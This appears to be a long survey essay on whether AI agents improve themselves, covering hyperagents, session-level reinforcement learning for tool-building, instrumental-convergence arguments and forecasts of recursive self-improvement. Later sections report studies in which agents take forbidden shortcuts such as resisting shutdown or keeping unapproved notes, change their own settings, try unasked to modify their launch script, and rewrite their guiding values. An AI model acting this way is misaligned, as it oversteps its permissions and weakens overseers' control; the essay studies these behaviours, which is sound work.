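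### Whether a better agent is a better improver

An expensive search would be easier to justify if each improvement made the next one easier to find, and forecasts of accelerating progress depend on this. Zhang, Hu and colleagues assume that it happens in DGM, because editing an agent's code is a programming task. Their evidence is indirect and limited: scores soon levelled off when the original agent made all the edits, but kept rising when improved agents edited themselves.

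AIDE², which the company Weco introduced in 2026, uses separate agents for solving tasks and improving capability. The inner agent, AIDE, does machine-learning research by writing, testing and refining programs. The outer agent rewrites AIDE's code and, according to the conference site AI Engineer, selects improvements under fixed evaluation budgets. The technology site Noqta reports that the outer agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and the inner one on the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. Over eight days and 100 steps, the outer agent found seven successively better versions of AIDE, and the other 93 steps also count as effort spent on improvement.

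These results show that one agent can improve another at research, but not that the improved agent would be better at improving agents. To test that, Weco would have to put a later version of AIDE in charge of the outer loop, with the same model and budget as the original, and compare the agents that the two versions produce.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that have one part that solves tasks and another, the improver, that can modify both parts. The researchers first let these hyperagents develop for 100 iterations on two tasks, predicting whether a conference would accept a paper and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. They then gave the hyperagents a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. For this task, they kept the improver fixed and gave it 50 attempts to produce a better grader. The measure, imp@50, is the best new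 grader's score on held-out problems minus the starting grader's score.

| What carried over from the earlier jobs | Median imp@50 over five runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.13 |
| Task-solving part only | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.56 |
| Improver only | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Both parts | 0.63 | 0.54 to 0.63 |

The improver accounts for almost the whole effect, so the hyperagents had become better at improving agents, not just at their original jobs. Much of what they added was record-keeping. One wrote code to track the scores of successive versions, and another stored notes on which versions had worked best and why, including a warning that a recent change had overcorrected an earlier fault. People had adapted the instructions of one version of DGM to the first two jobs, but that version gained nothing when it moved to the third.

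The size of the effect is harder to interpret. The original agent scored zero at grading because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so the gain of 0.63 reflects both learning to give usable answers and learning to grade well. The measure also counts attempts rather than tokens, so an improver could look better by using more tokens per attempt.

In a longer experiment, the advantage from earlier experience was much smaller. The improvers could keep changing themselves, and each hyperagent had 200 iterations on the grading job. Those with earlier experience reached 0.64 and those without it reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experience seems to have helped early on, but the others largely caught up. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. The language model stayed the same throughout,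 and the hyperagents could not change how the system chose parents or scored new versions.

A head start can still be worth the iterations spent gaining it, depending on how often the agent uses it. The experienced hyperagents had spent 100 iterations on paper review and robotics, and then needed 50 on grading to reach 0.63. The fresh ones reached a similar score on grading within 200, and possibly much sooner. If grading were the only later job, the experienced hyperagents would save at most 50 iterations in total, although their first 100 also produced useful agents for the other two jobs. The saving could be much larger if the same improver could start each of ten new jobs at this level, but the transfer tests covered only one.

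## Training agents to invest for later tasks

The hyperagents became better at improving agents by rewriting code, without changing their language model. A developer can also use reinforcement learning to train the model itself to invest effort well for later tasks. What the agent learns about building tools then depends on which tasks count towards the score.

### What the score covers

Suppose building a tool lowers an agent's score on the current task by 3 points and raises its score on each of the next nine by 1 point. If training scores each task separately, building the tool has a return of −3, because training credits the later gains to what the agent did in the later tasks, such as calling the tool. The agent may learn to use any tools it finds, but it learns not to build them. If training scores all ten tasks together, building the tool has a return of −3 + 9 = +6, and the agent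 learns to build it.

Another option is to score only the last task, as *MAGE* (2026) does for agents that play several games against the same opponent. This ignores the effort spent building tools, so even a tool that the agent later uses only once looks worthwhile.

| What training scores | Return from a tool with nine later uses | Return from a tool with one later use |
|---|---|---|
| Each task alone | −3 | −3 |
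| The whole session | +6 | −2 |
| The last task only | +1 | +1 |

Only the session score favours building in the first case but not in the second. But a session score that heavily discounts later points can still discourage a good investment. If each task counts *γ* times as much as the one before, the net return from nine later uses is −3 + *γ* + *γ*² + … + *γ*⁹, which is positive only when *γ* is above about 0.77.

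Meta-learning trains a system across many tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. A common method in reinforcement learning is to score a whole session.

### RL²

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, gave an early and clear demonstration. Their agent was a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. Training repeated four steps:

1. The procedure draws a new environment at random, such as a maze with a hidden target.
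2. The agent makes several attempts in that environment. At each step it receives what it can observe, its previous action, the reward for that action, and a signal that shows whether the attempt has ended.
3. The network keeps its internal state between attempts and clears it only when the environment changes.
4. The procedure adjusts the weights to increase the total discounted reward over all the attempts.

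The agent's weights change slowly over many environments, while its internal state changes quickly within each one. The procedure rewards exploration only indirectly, because what the agent finds in the first attempt can raise its reward in the second.

In the maze, the agent earned 1 point for reaching the target and lost 0.04 for every step. Successful first attempts took 52 steps on average and second attempts took 39. In mazes larger than those the agent had trained on, the average fell from 180 steps on the first attempt to 152 on the second. The agent sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again. These figures come from the best training run, and other runs did much worse.

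Duan and colleagues also used bandit problems, in which the agent chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payout rates. With ten machines and 100 pulls, RL² collected 83.5 points, about the same as the 82.8 collected by the Gittins index, a near-optimal method from statistics. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, RL² collected 439 points and the Gittins index 464. The same network matched the Gittins index when they trained it to copy that method, so it could carry out a better strategy than the one it had learned from reward.

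### Why training on whole sessions can still fail

An investment has no value to an agent that can't yet use what it made. In the tool example, suppose the agent uses its tool on a fraction *u* of the nine later tasks. The return from building is −3 + 9*u*, which is negative when *u* is below one third. Early in training, the agent may use its tools less often than that. Training then makes building rarer, so the agent gets less practice using tools and may never learn that building them can be worthwhile.

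Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, produced this failure in a simple bandit problem. One machine always gave 0.5 points. The others averaged zero as a group, but the best of them usually gave more than 0.5. In four of five training runs, RL² learned to pull only the fixed-reward machine and collected 50 points in 100 pulls. Over all five runs it averaged 56, while their method, First-Explore, averaged 128. When they cut the fixed reward to zero, RL² explored and did well, even though the change only reduced the available reward.

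First-Explore trains exploring and exploiting as separate behaviours that share most of one network. The training procedure scores an exploiting attempt on its own reward, and an exploring attempt on whether the exploiting attempt that follows beats the earlier ones. Training therefore doesn't penalize the agent for giving up immediate reward to explore. After training, the researchers test how many exploring attempts the agent should make before it switches to exploiting. In a set of dark rooms with hidden treasures and traps, exploring for the first two of ten attempts worked best, earning 2.0 points compared with 0.2 for RL².

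Losses during exploration affect only when the agent stops exploring. This helps the agent learn, but nothing discourages it from taking expensive or harmful actions while it explores. Norman and Clune give the example of a robot chef that damages a kitchen while trying a new recipe.

DREAM, the method in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020), separates the two behaviours in another way. During training, each environment has an identity number. The exploiting part of the agent receives a compressed code *z* made from that number, which keeps only the information that helps with the task. It can therefore learn to act well before the agent knows how to explore. The exploring part then learns to recover the same information from experience. For each step it earns

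log *q*(*z* | experience after the step) − log *q*(*z* | experience before it) − *c*,

where *q* is the probability that a predictor gives to the right code and *c* is a small charge for taking a step.

In one test, the agent didn't know where each bus went but could find out from a map. DREAM learned to read the map first. Two methods that trained exploring and exploiting together did no better than an agent that never explored. For a simple class of problems, Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that DREAM needs fewer training samples than RL² by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the exploration.

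The same separation might help with tool-building. A developer could first train an agent to use good tools written by someone else, and only then reward it for making its own.

### Language models that learn from earlier attempts

LaMer applies session-level reward to language-model agents. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the small open model Qwen3-4B has up to three attempts at a task. After a failed attempt, it writes a reflection on what went wrong and reads it before trying again. The return for an action in attempt *n* is

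*G* = *g*ₙ + *γg*ₙ₊₁ + *γ*²*g*ₙ₊₂ + …,

where *g*ₙ is the reward still to come in that attempt and the other terms are the rewards from later attempts. The reward from the next attempt also trains the reflection, so the model learns to write notes that help.

The table shows the share of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts under LaMer and under the strongest conventional training method. The conventional methods treated every attempt as independent.

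| Task | Training | One attempt | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Conventional | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | Conventional | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| Online shopping | Conventional | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| Online shopping | LaMer | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |

In MineSweeper and shopping, LaMer did worse on the first attempt and much better by the second, as one would expect from an agent that gives up some early success to gather information. A discount *γ* of 0.6 worked best for Sokoban and shopping, while MineSweeper, where the agent has to uncover hidden cells, benefited from 0.9.

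The reflections were more useful than a full record of what had happened. In MineSweeper, the agent solved 80.5% of boards when it kept only its reflections, 69.5% when it kept only the records and 74.4% when it kept both. Both kinds of training used the same number of attempts, but LaMer took about twice as long because its attempts had to run one after another.

LaMer's three attempts are all at the same task, so what it learns to do still counts as task effort under the stricter standard. *LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) trains models on sequences of different tasks that share a hidden pattern. In one game, the model must find a secret number between 1 and 1,000, but the number is always 137 or 793. A model that treats every round as new needs about nine guesses each time, while one that notices the pattern needs one or two. Training on the score of the whole sequence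 made models better at finding such patterns, including in games they had not trained on.

Mittal and colleagues also devised a test that measures exploration and exploitation separately. Agent A plays the first *K* tasks, then agent B inherits the full history and plays the rest. Changing A while keeping B the same measures exploration by the difference in B's scores. Changing B while keeping A the same measures exploitation. By this test, training improved both, and the larger gain came from exploration in some games and from exploitation in others.

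This kind of training is still small in scale. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) used only five training environments, and its model's context window kept the interactions fairly short.

### Training that favours early exploitation

Training can also make language models explore less. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen models on bandit problems with five machines and 50 pulls, then tested them over 300 pulls. It compared several rewards, the first of which was the payout itself. The second measured how close the chosen machine's true average payout came to the best machine's. The third gave a point whenever the model made the same choice as UCB, a standard bandit method. The table shows results for the larger model, which has 7 billion weights. The last column gives the share of sessions in which the model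 never chose the best machine again after pull 50.

| Agent | Average payout | Pulls on the best machine | Abandoned the best machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.79 | 63.1% | 0% |
| Trained on payouts | 1.01 | 79.8% | 1.6% |
| Trained on closeness to the best | 1.01 | 81.1% | 3.1% |
| Trained to match UCB | 1.05 | 85.7% | 7.8% |
| UCB | 1.04 | 80.6% | 3.1% |
| Always pulls the current leader | 1.01 | 71.7% | 25.0% |

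The model trained to match UCB earned the most on average, but it also gave up on the best machine more often than the other trained models in the table. Its written reasoning shows how this happened. UCB pulls the machine with the highest value of

*Q* + *C*√(log *t* / *N*),

where *Q* is the machine's average payout so far, *N* is the number of times the agent has pulled it, *t* is the total number of pulls, and *C* is a constant. If the agent neglects a machine, *t* keeps growing while *N* does not, so UCB eventually tries that machine again. The trained model nearly always wrote log(*N* + 1) in place of log *t*. A neglected machine's value then never changes, and the agent can ignore it forever.

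Chen, Chen and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which scored each choice separately. Late in a session, UCB mostly pulls the leading machine, so the model could earn most of the points by doing the same. The two models trained on rewards from the whole session abandoned the best machine in only one and two of 64 test sessions respectively, so the experiment is weak evidence that session-level reward causes the problem. It is better evidence that average reward can rise while a model learns a habit that occasionally fails badly.

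### Rewarding skills and memories by their later use

SAGE, the method in *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), trains an agent to write functions it can reuse. The agent works on pairs of similar tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. It earns 1 point for each task it completes successfully. If it succeeds at the second task and uses a function from the first, it earns a bonus point for the second task, and another for the first if it succeeded at that too.

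After this training, Qwen2.5-32B solved 72.0% of the test tasks and completed all three related tasks in 60.7% of scenarios. The same model trained without a skill library reached 69.2% and 51.8%. When Wang, Yan and colleagues removed the bonus and rewarded only task outcomes, the figures were 69.8% and 55.4%. The bonus helped, but less than one might expect from the −3 and +6 in the tool example. This is probably because the agent has to write code for the first task anyway, so making that code reusable takes little extra effort.

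The saved functions mainly improved efficiency and consistency. With an empty library, the trained agent still solved 71.4% of tasks, but completed only 54.8% of scenarios and wrote 1,937 tokens per task instead of 1,475.

Before reinforcement learning, SAGE also needed to train the model on records of Claude 3.5 Sonnet doing tasks with a skill library. Without those records, the final success rate was 40.7%. This fits the argument that an agent must be able to use tools before it can learn to make them, though the records also taught the model how to do the tasks.

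The design gives the agent no practice at deciding when not to write a reusable function. The second task always resembles the first, so a reusable function is always likely to be useful, and the agent earns the bonus for using the function whether or not it helped.

Several methods leave the agent unchanged and train a separate model, called a curator, to manage what the agent saves. *SkillOS* (2026) rewards its curator for the agent's results on later related tasks and for keeping skills concise. *EASE* (2026) averages the results from the second task onwards, because the agent starts the first with nothing saved. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) rewards its curator based on how well a model answers later questions from the stored memory, and penalizes it for storing too much.

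These methods must identify which earlier decision deserves credit for a success many tasks later. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) uses the reward at the end of each task and acknowledges that tidying the memory may help later tasks without earning credit. *Just-in-Time Memory* (2026) avoids the delay by storing raw records and having the curator write notes from them only when a new task arrives. The current task then shows whether the notes helped, but the curator has to write new notes for every task.

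### Why coding agents might build tools too early

The agents in AllocBench usually waited before keeping a coloured ball but wrote scripts at the first opportunity. Wang and Xu suggest that this comes from how developers train models to write code. Their explanation has four parts:

1. **Practice problems are unrelated.** Public datasets for training coding models present one separate problem after another.
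2. **Training scores each problem alone.** Nothing carries over to the next problem, so a tool has no later value and using up a limited allowance has no later cost.
3. **Long answers lose points.** Some developers penalise length when they train reasoning models, which favours the most direct solution to the problem in hand.
4. **A request for code brings out the habits from this practice.** The model then concentrates on the visible problem, even if it can plan ahead in other settings.

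The first two premises predict early building in AllocBench, rather than too little building as in the −3 example. A script in AllocBench earns a point on the current problem, while the loss from using up one of three places comes later. An agent that ignores the future would ignore that loss as well as any later benefit.

The difference between balls and scripts supports the fourth premise. Public information about training offers some support for the other premises. OpenAI and Anthropic have said that they use reinforcement learning on coding problems, but they don't disclose the details, so outsiders can't check whether the problems are unrelated or how the companies score them.

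The explanation fits Haiku less well, because Haiku kept making early claims with code even with a 24-point penalty for each. An agent that cared only about the current score would not have given up 24 points to gain 1. Haiku's behaviour looks more like a fixed habit of answering a problem with code than a short-sighted calculation. Such a habit could come from reinforcement learning, but also from the human-written code in a model's earlier training.

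Wang and Xu present the explanation as a conjecture. Their experiment with Qwen does not test it, because they never changed how the model practised coding.

A direct test would start with a model that has had no reinforcement learning on code but can already use saved tools. Researchers would train four copies on the same coding problems, allowing each a limited number of saved tools. They would group the problems into sessions of unrelated problems for two copies and into sessions where some kinds of problem recur for the other two. Within each pair, they would score one copy on each problem separately and the other on the whole session during training. If the conjecture is right, both copies scored problem by problem will build tools early, and the copy with recurring problems and a session score will learn to wait when waiting improves that score.

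The researchers should also measure early building before training. If the model already builds tools as soon as it sees a task, reinforcement learning on code can't be the original cause. In some test sessions, building immediately should be the right choice, so that a copy that has only learned to delay does badly. Giving one copy's tools to another, as in LatentGym, would show whether a copy had become better at choosing what to build or only at using the tools.

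Such a test could take a lot of training time. LaMer's training took twice as long with only three attempts in sequence, and an AllocBench stream has 60 problems. Longer sessions also make it harder to tell which early decision led to a later success. *Connect the Dots* (2026) reports that training failed in one environment when it assigned credit only coarsely across a sequence, but worked when it assigned credit more finely.

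## Whether agents improve themselves without being told to

In most studies so far, researchers had already decided that the agent should improve. They asked it to write tools, trained it to put effort into improving itself, or built a system, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, designed to rewrite its own code. According to a well-known argument, capable agents will work on their own abilities even if nobody asks them to, because greater ability helps with almost any other goal they might have.

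### The argument from goals

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems with goals will have "drives" to understand how they work and to improve themselves, meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls the more general idea the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals because these help them achieve their final ones. For example, faster reasoning would help both an agent that wants to prove theorems and one that wants to sell shoes.

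For self-improvement, the argument needs five premises:

1. The agent has lasting goals.
2. Greater ability would help it reach them.
3. The agent can see this.
4. The improvement costs less than it returns.
5. The improvement does not change the goals.

A language-model agent may not have lasting goals. It often stops when the task ends and starts the next one with an empty context window. Its users can probably supply a lasting goal, for example by having it handle a company's support requests for a year, but then its reason to improve depends on how people use it as well as on how intelligent it is. Some lasting goals give an agent a reason not to improve. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI that aims to use as few resources as possible, or to be as unintelligent as possible. These exceptions don't refute the thesis, since Bostrom claims only that it covers a wide range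 of goals.

Sharadin objects in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. This problem is less serious for an agent with a measurable task, where an action promotes the goal if it raises the expected score. Even then, an ability helps only if it is relevant to the task, so a better chess engine would not help an agent repair software.

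Agents also misjudge what would help them. In SkillsBench, they did worse with skills they had written than with no skills. However, an agent might improve itself without understanding why it should. Claude Haiku 4.5's wasteful early claims in AllocBench looked like a habit, and the same habit would be useful in work where tools are worth acquiring.

The premise that goals stay the same is doubtful when an agent retrains its own weights. One customer-service model, trained to prefer better answers, learned to hand customers to a person immediately. Saving programs is less likely to change an agent's goals, so an agent that wanted to protect them could write tools instead of retraining. It is also unclear how stable an intelligent agent's goals would be. In an essay for the IEET, an ethics institute, John Danaher notes that Bostrom's defence of his wider argument seems to assume stable goals,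 but some of Bostrom's examples have agents changing their final goals to win cooperation. Danaher suspects that such agents would only pretend to change them.

### Why short tasks give little reason to improve

Even if an agent has a lasting goal, the goal is safe, and the agent knows that more ability would help achieve it, improving itself can still be a mistake because of the effort involved. On a short task, too little work remains for most tools to save as much effort as they took to build, and a more intelligent agent would be more likely to see this and not build them.

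This objection has two limits. If the agent would otherwise fail, success may be worth the effort of even a demanding improvement. Some improvements, such as changing one setting, also take almost no effort and can save that much within a few minutes.

Bostrom makes his strongest claim about cognitive enhancement for a much narrower case, an agent that has "fairly unbounded" goals and is in a position to become the first superintelligence. He writes that "at least in this special case" a rational agent would value cognitive enhancement very highly (quoted in Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence*). An agent with one support request and a token limit is far from that case.

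In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), Omohundro adds that self-improvement leads systems to allocate their computing resources by a universal principle, which he bases on microeconomics. An agent that allocated resources this way would compare improving itself with working on the task, and would often choose the task. It would improve itself only when it expected to use the improvement enough later.

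### Ability, recognition and choice

A test of whether agents improve themselves without being told to can measure three things. Ability is whether an agent can make an improvement when told to. Recognition is whether it notices on its own that the improvement is possible and would help. Choice is whether it then makes the improvement without instructions. Researchers call an agent's tendency to choose something its propensity.

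An agent that doesn't improve itself may be unable to, or may not have noticed the opportunity. It may also have seen the opportunity and decided against it, which is sensible if little work remains or if the rules forbid the change. A test that records only whether the agent improved itself can't distinguish between these explanations.

Most of the evidence so far is about whether agents can improve their own capability, rather than whether they choose to. PostTrainBench, for instance, told agents to train models. AllocBench does measure choice, because the agent could decline to build a tool, but its instructions described the option of building one, so the agent had little need to recognise that option on its own.

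### A setting that makes the agent faster

*MISR* (Fronsdal and Lindner, 2024) tested recognition more directly. In two of its tasks, the agent had ten minutes of simulated time to do ten multiplications or solve a chain of ten puzzles. Each reply took a long time, which the agent could see from a clock reading in every message. An option in a settings file would speed up its replies, and a separate document explained the option. The agent could make this improvement with one small edit, without breaking any stated rule.

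Fronsdal and Lindner used two hints to make the opportunity easier to find. In one, they told the agent that its replies were slow and that it could turn on acceleration. In the other, they told it where its settings were. Both hints also had weaker forms, such as a suggestion to look at the time on each message. In a separate test of ability, they instructed the agent to turn on acceleration. The table shows how often each model did so.

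| Model | Instructed to | Multiplication, both full hints | Puzzles, both full hints | Both tasks, no hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
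| DeepSeek 67B | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 20 |

All six models could usually make the change, but none made it without hints. In the puzzle task, weakening or removing either hint reduced every model's successes to zero. The samples are small, so a model with no successes in 20 attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 17%.

Fronsdal and Lindner conclude that the models could not do the necessary reasoning about themselves without help. The multiplication task is weak evidence for this because some agents didn't need the faster setting. Without hints, GPT-4o mini finished within the time limit in seven of ten attempts and GPT-4o in five. Sonnet never did, so its failure to change the setting is stronger evidence. The puzzles are a better test because no model solved them without hints, while Sonnet solved them in six of ten attempts with both full hints.

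In another task, the agent could send only five messages, too few for the work, but it could raise the limit in its settings. Sonnet never did this without a hint. It did so in all ten attempts when given a hint to check any change to its settings before making it, although no hint mentioned the limit. Every message showed how many were left, so the limit was easy to see. Without a hint, it probably did not occur to Sonnet that it could change its own settings.

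Leaving a faulty tool unrepaired can be reasonable when the agent won't need it again. In one test, the agent had to do a single multiplication with a faulty calculator program. Without hints, GPT-4o gave the right answer in five of ten attempts but repaired the program in only two, so it sometimes found the answer another way.

All these runs used instructions that encouraged the agent to think about its own limitations. In Fronsdal and Lindner's trials, such instructions improved results by 5% to 20%, depending on the task, so the table probably overstates what the models would do under ordinary instructions. But the models date from 2024, and much more capable ones may notice what these missed. Fronsdal and Lindner also cite a 2024 report by Lu and others of agents that tried, without being asked, to modify the script that launched them, though this anecdote does not show how often that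 happens.

### Shortcuts that help but break the rules

More recently, *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) measured how often agents take a useful shortcut that, in most conditions, goes against their instructions. The shortcuts included behaviour that the instrumental argument predicts, such as acquiring resources or resisting shutdown, and some ordinary workplace violations. None of the seven tasks tested self-improvement, though in the closest one an agent could keep unapproved notes for its future sessions.

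Ten models attempted each of the seven tasks three times under each of eight conditions. They took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Gemini 3 Flash took it in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, together accounting for two thirds of the cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it in 168 runs each. Three tasks accounted for 73 of the 86 cases, and the other 13 were spread over 960 runs of the remaining four tasks, which include the one with the notes.

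The conditions changed one thing at a time. In the baseline, the rules forbade the shortcut and agents had an approved way to finish the task. They took the shortcut in 1.9% of runs.

| Change in the situation | Change in the shortcut rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Approved route blocked | +15.7 |
| Shortcut permitted | +6.2 |
| Rule made vague | +4.8 |
| Success described as critical | 0.0 |
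| Existential stakes added to critical success | −0.5 |
| Permitted shortcut made useless | −7.6 |

The last row is the best evidence that usefulness matters. Agents took a permitted shortcut in about 8% of runs when it helped with the task and in about 0.5% when it didn't. This fits the instrumental argument, although Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that we can't infer an agent's goals from its behaviour alone. They also found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests. In most of the cases they audited, the agent had tried the approved route first.

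The high-stakes result is less informative than it looks because the approved route was open in those runs, and agents almost always completed the task when that route was open. Raising the stakes gives an agent little reason to take a shortcut it doesn't need. Raising them with the approved route blocked would be a better test.

No condition combined a blocked route with a permitted shortcut. That combination would be closest to ordinary self-improvement, where an agent can't easily finish the work with its current abilities and is allowed to write a tool. When the route was blocked and the shortcut forbidden, agents still followed the rule in more than 80% of runs. Some of that restraint presumably comes from obedience, so the 5.1% can't be used to estimate how often agents would improve themselves when the rules allow it.

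Small changes made a large difference here too. In a follow-up on the three tasks with the most cases, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the approved route was blocked. Adding either a reminder of the policy or an approved way to report that the task was stuck reduced this to 4 of 18.

### A few lines about how to improve

Instructions can also influence what an agent does once it has begun to improve something. Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, had Claude Opus 5 work on a solver, a program that produces answers to one kind of problem. The six tasks included packing circles into a square, matching product records and playing the game 2048. Each run had 15 sessions of up to half an hour. In every session the agent did the following:

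1. It read its instructions and the notes from earlier sessions.
2. It chose the change to the solver that best fitted the values in its instructions.
3. It made the change and tested it on practice data.
4. It recorded the result and saved the code for the next session.

The agent kept no memory between sessions apart from the saved files. A separate program scored the solvers on held-out data.

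The instructions differed only in a short statement of values, based on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. The "openness" statement was an instruction to prefer bold changes to safe adjustments, and "conservation" was the opposite. "Self-enhancement" and "self-transcendence" formed a second opposing pair. One control group received a sentence saying that the agent had no values, and another received irrelevant text of similar length. There were ten runs for each statement on each task.

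With the tasks on a common scale, a solver built under openness would beat one built under conservation about 79% of the time and one built with no values about 69% of the time. Conservation did worse than no values, while self-enhancement made no clear difference. On one task, drawing a shape under geometric constraints, every openness run beat every conservation run.

The statements also changed what the agents built. On every task, agents given openness statements wrote longer and more complex solvers on average than agents given no values, while agents given conservation statements wrote shorter ones. In the shape-drawing task, all the conservation solvers kept a column-based search method, and all the openness solvers used other methods. Language models that reviewed the solvers rated the openness ones harder to maintain on average in the two tasks Liang and colleagues examined. In 2048,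 the differences between values were less than half as large when the agent could only tune a fixed game engine.

The agents were told to improve throughout, so the experiment can't show whether they would have started without that instruction. It does show that a few lines can push an agent towards replacing a method instead of adjusting it, which affects how much effort goes into an improvement.

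In a variation on the shape-drawing task, the agents could also rewrite their values in each session. The differences between groups shrank about threefold, as openness runs got worse and conservation runs got better. Most of the rewritten statements became highly specific to the task, and they tended to grow to several times their original length. This suggests that whatever guides an agent may not survive the agent's own revisions, but the evidence is limited because the agents were still working towards the same task score and only the advice about how to reach it had changed.

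### Why ability is a poor guide to propensity

GPT-4o could turn on the faster setting every time someone asked, but it never did so without a hint. Measuring only its ability would therefore have greatly overestimated how often it would improve itself. An agent that rarely improves itself under ordinary instructions may also do so nearly every time once a single sentence is added, as Sonnet did with its message limit. A low rate under ordinary instructions therefore gives little assurance about what an agent will do for an operator who wants it to improve.

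Agents' tendency to improve themselves also seems to depend heavily on the situation. The same models behaved differently when the approved route was blocked, when a shortcut stopped being useful, or when someone reminded them of a rule. A single rate of unprompted self-improvement would mean little without a description of what the agent knew, what it could gain and what the rules allowed. These studies don't give such a rate for current models, even for the simplest case, where an improvement is useful and permitted but nobody has mentioned it.

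## What agents' investment implies for forecasts of self-improvement

AI companies already direct agents to help build the next generation of AI. Forecasts of accelerating progress therefore depend more on how much each improvement helps with the next one than on whether agents improve themselves unprompted.

### What forecasters mean by the term

People may agree on all the facts but disagree about whether recursive self-improvement (RSI) has begun, because they define the term differently. In a note for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill compare the definitions. Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, among others, count any feedback in which AI's abilities help produce better AI. Nathan Lambert requires feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, require a system that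 autonomously designs and develops its own successor, which they write has not happened yet.

A company could meet either of the two stricter definitions without meeting the other. Its progress could accelerate while people still choose every experiment, or slow down despite full automation if each new idea took much more work to find than the last. The mathematician I.J. Good overlooked this second possibility in 1965, when he wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion.

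In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) examine self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI capability grows at an increasing rate even when outside inputs such as staff and computing power stay fixed. They use "intelligence explosion" only for the more extreme case in which capability becomes infinite in a finite time.

### From better agents to faster progress

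An argument that self-improving agents will bring about such an acceleration has to establish the following:

1. Agents' improvements last.
2. The improvements carry over to AI research.
3. They make agents better at finding the next improvement.
4. Returns do not shrink faster than ability grows.
5. Computing power, people and testing do not become the limit.

The evidence is strongest that agents' improvements last, since chess agents kept using engines they had written many games earlier. It is less certain that improvements carry over to other tasks, because a chess engine doesn't help with AI research. Some agents can train useful models, but many of agents' changes to training code made it worse.

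Experience made the hyperagents better at improving agents, but hyperagents without that experience largely caught up in a longer experiment. Returns shrank quickly in the one run of ELITE that its developers examined. For the methods in *The RSI Tax* that tested each change, testing accounted for most of the learning cost.

Most of these studies changed only the harness, which helps a model use the abilities it already has. Once the harness does that well, improving it further adds little, but a new model can raise the limit on performance. Shrinking returns in harness studies are therefore weak evidence that returns to model training will shrink as fast.

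Harness studies could also make self-improvement look easier than it is. An agent can test a harness edit on real tasks within hours, but a training method that works on a small model may not work on a large one. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Hans Gundlach and others that training methods became 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale and 2.5 times as efficient at the scale of the largest models. An agent that can run only small experiments may therefore pick the wrong methods.

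### A model of the feedback loop

The central quantity in Cunningham and colleagues' model is algorithmic efficiency, *A*, which doubles if a new method reaches the same capability with half the training compute. One simple measure of it is the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. That time fell by a factor of 700 in seven years.

More efficient methods lead to more capable AI, and more capable AI finds new methods faster. The model describes each link with an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input. Let

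- *a* be the direct effect of efficiency on the pace of discovery, since past ideas can help researchers find new ones or leave fewer to find;
- *b* be the effect of AI capability on the pace of discovery;
- *c* be the effect of efficiency on AI capability.

To find the strength of the loop that runs through AI capability, one multiplies the elasticities along it. The total effect of efficiency on the pace of discovery is then

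*E* = *a* + *bc*,

and acceleration is self-sustaining when *E* is greater than one.

The threshold is one because a larger *A* needs larger gains to keep growing at the same percentage rate. When *A* doubles, gains arrive 1.8 times as fast if *E* is 0.85, so percentage growth slows, and 2.2 times as fast if *E* is 1.15, so it speeds up. With *a* = 0.4 and *c* = 1.5, raising *b* from 0.3 to 0.5 raises *E* from 0.85 to 1.15. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, economists have found that *a* is well below one, so whether *E* exceeds one depends mostly on what AI adds.

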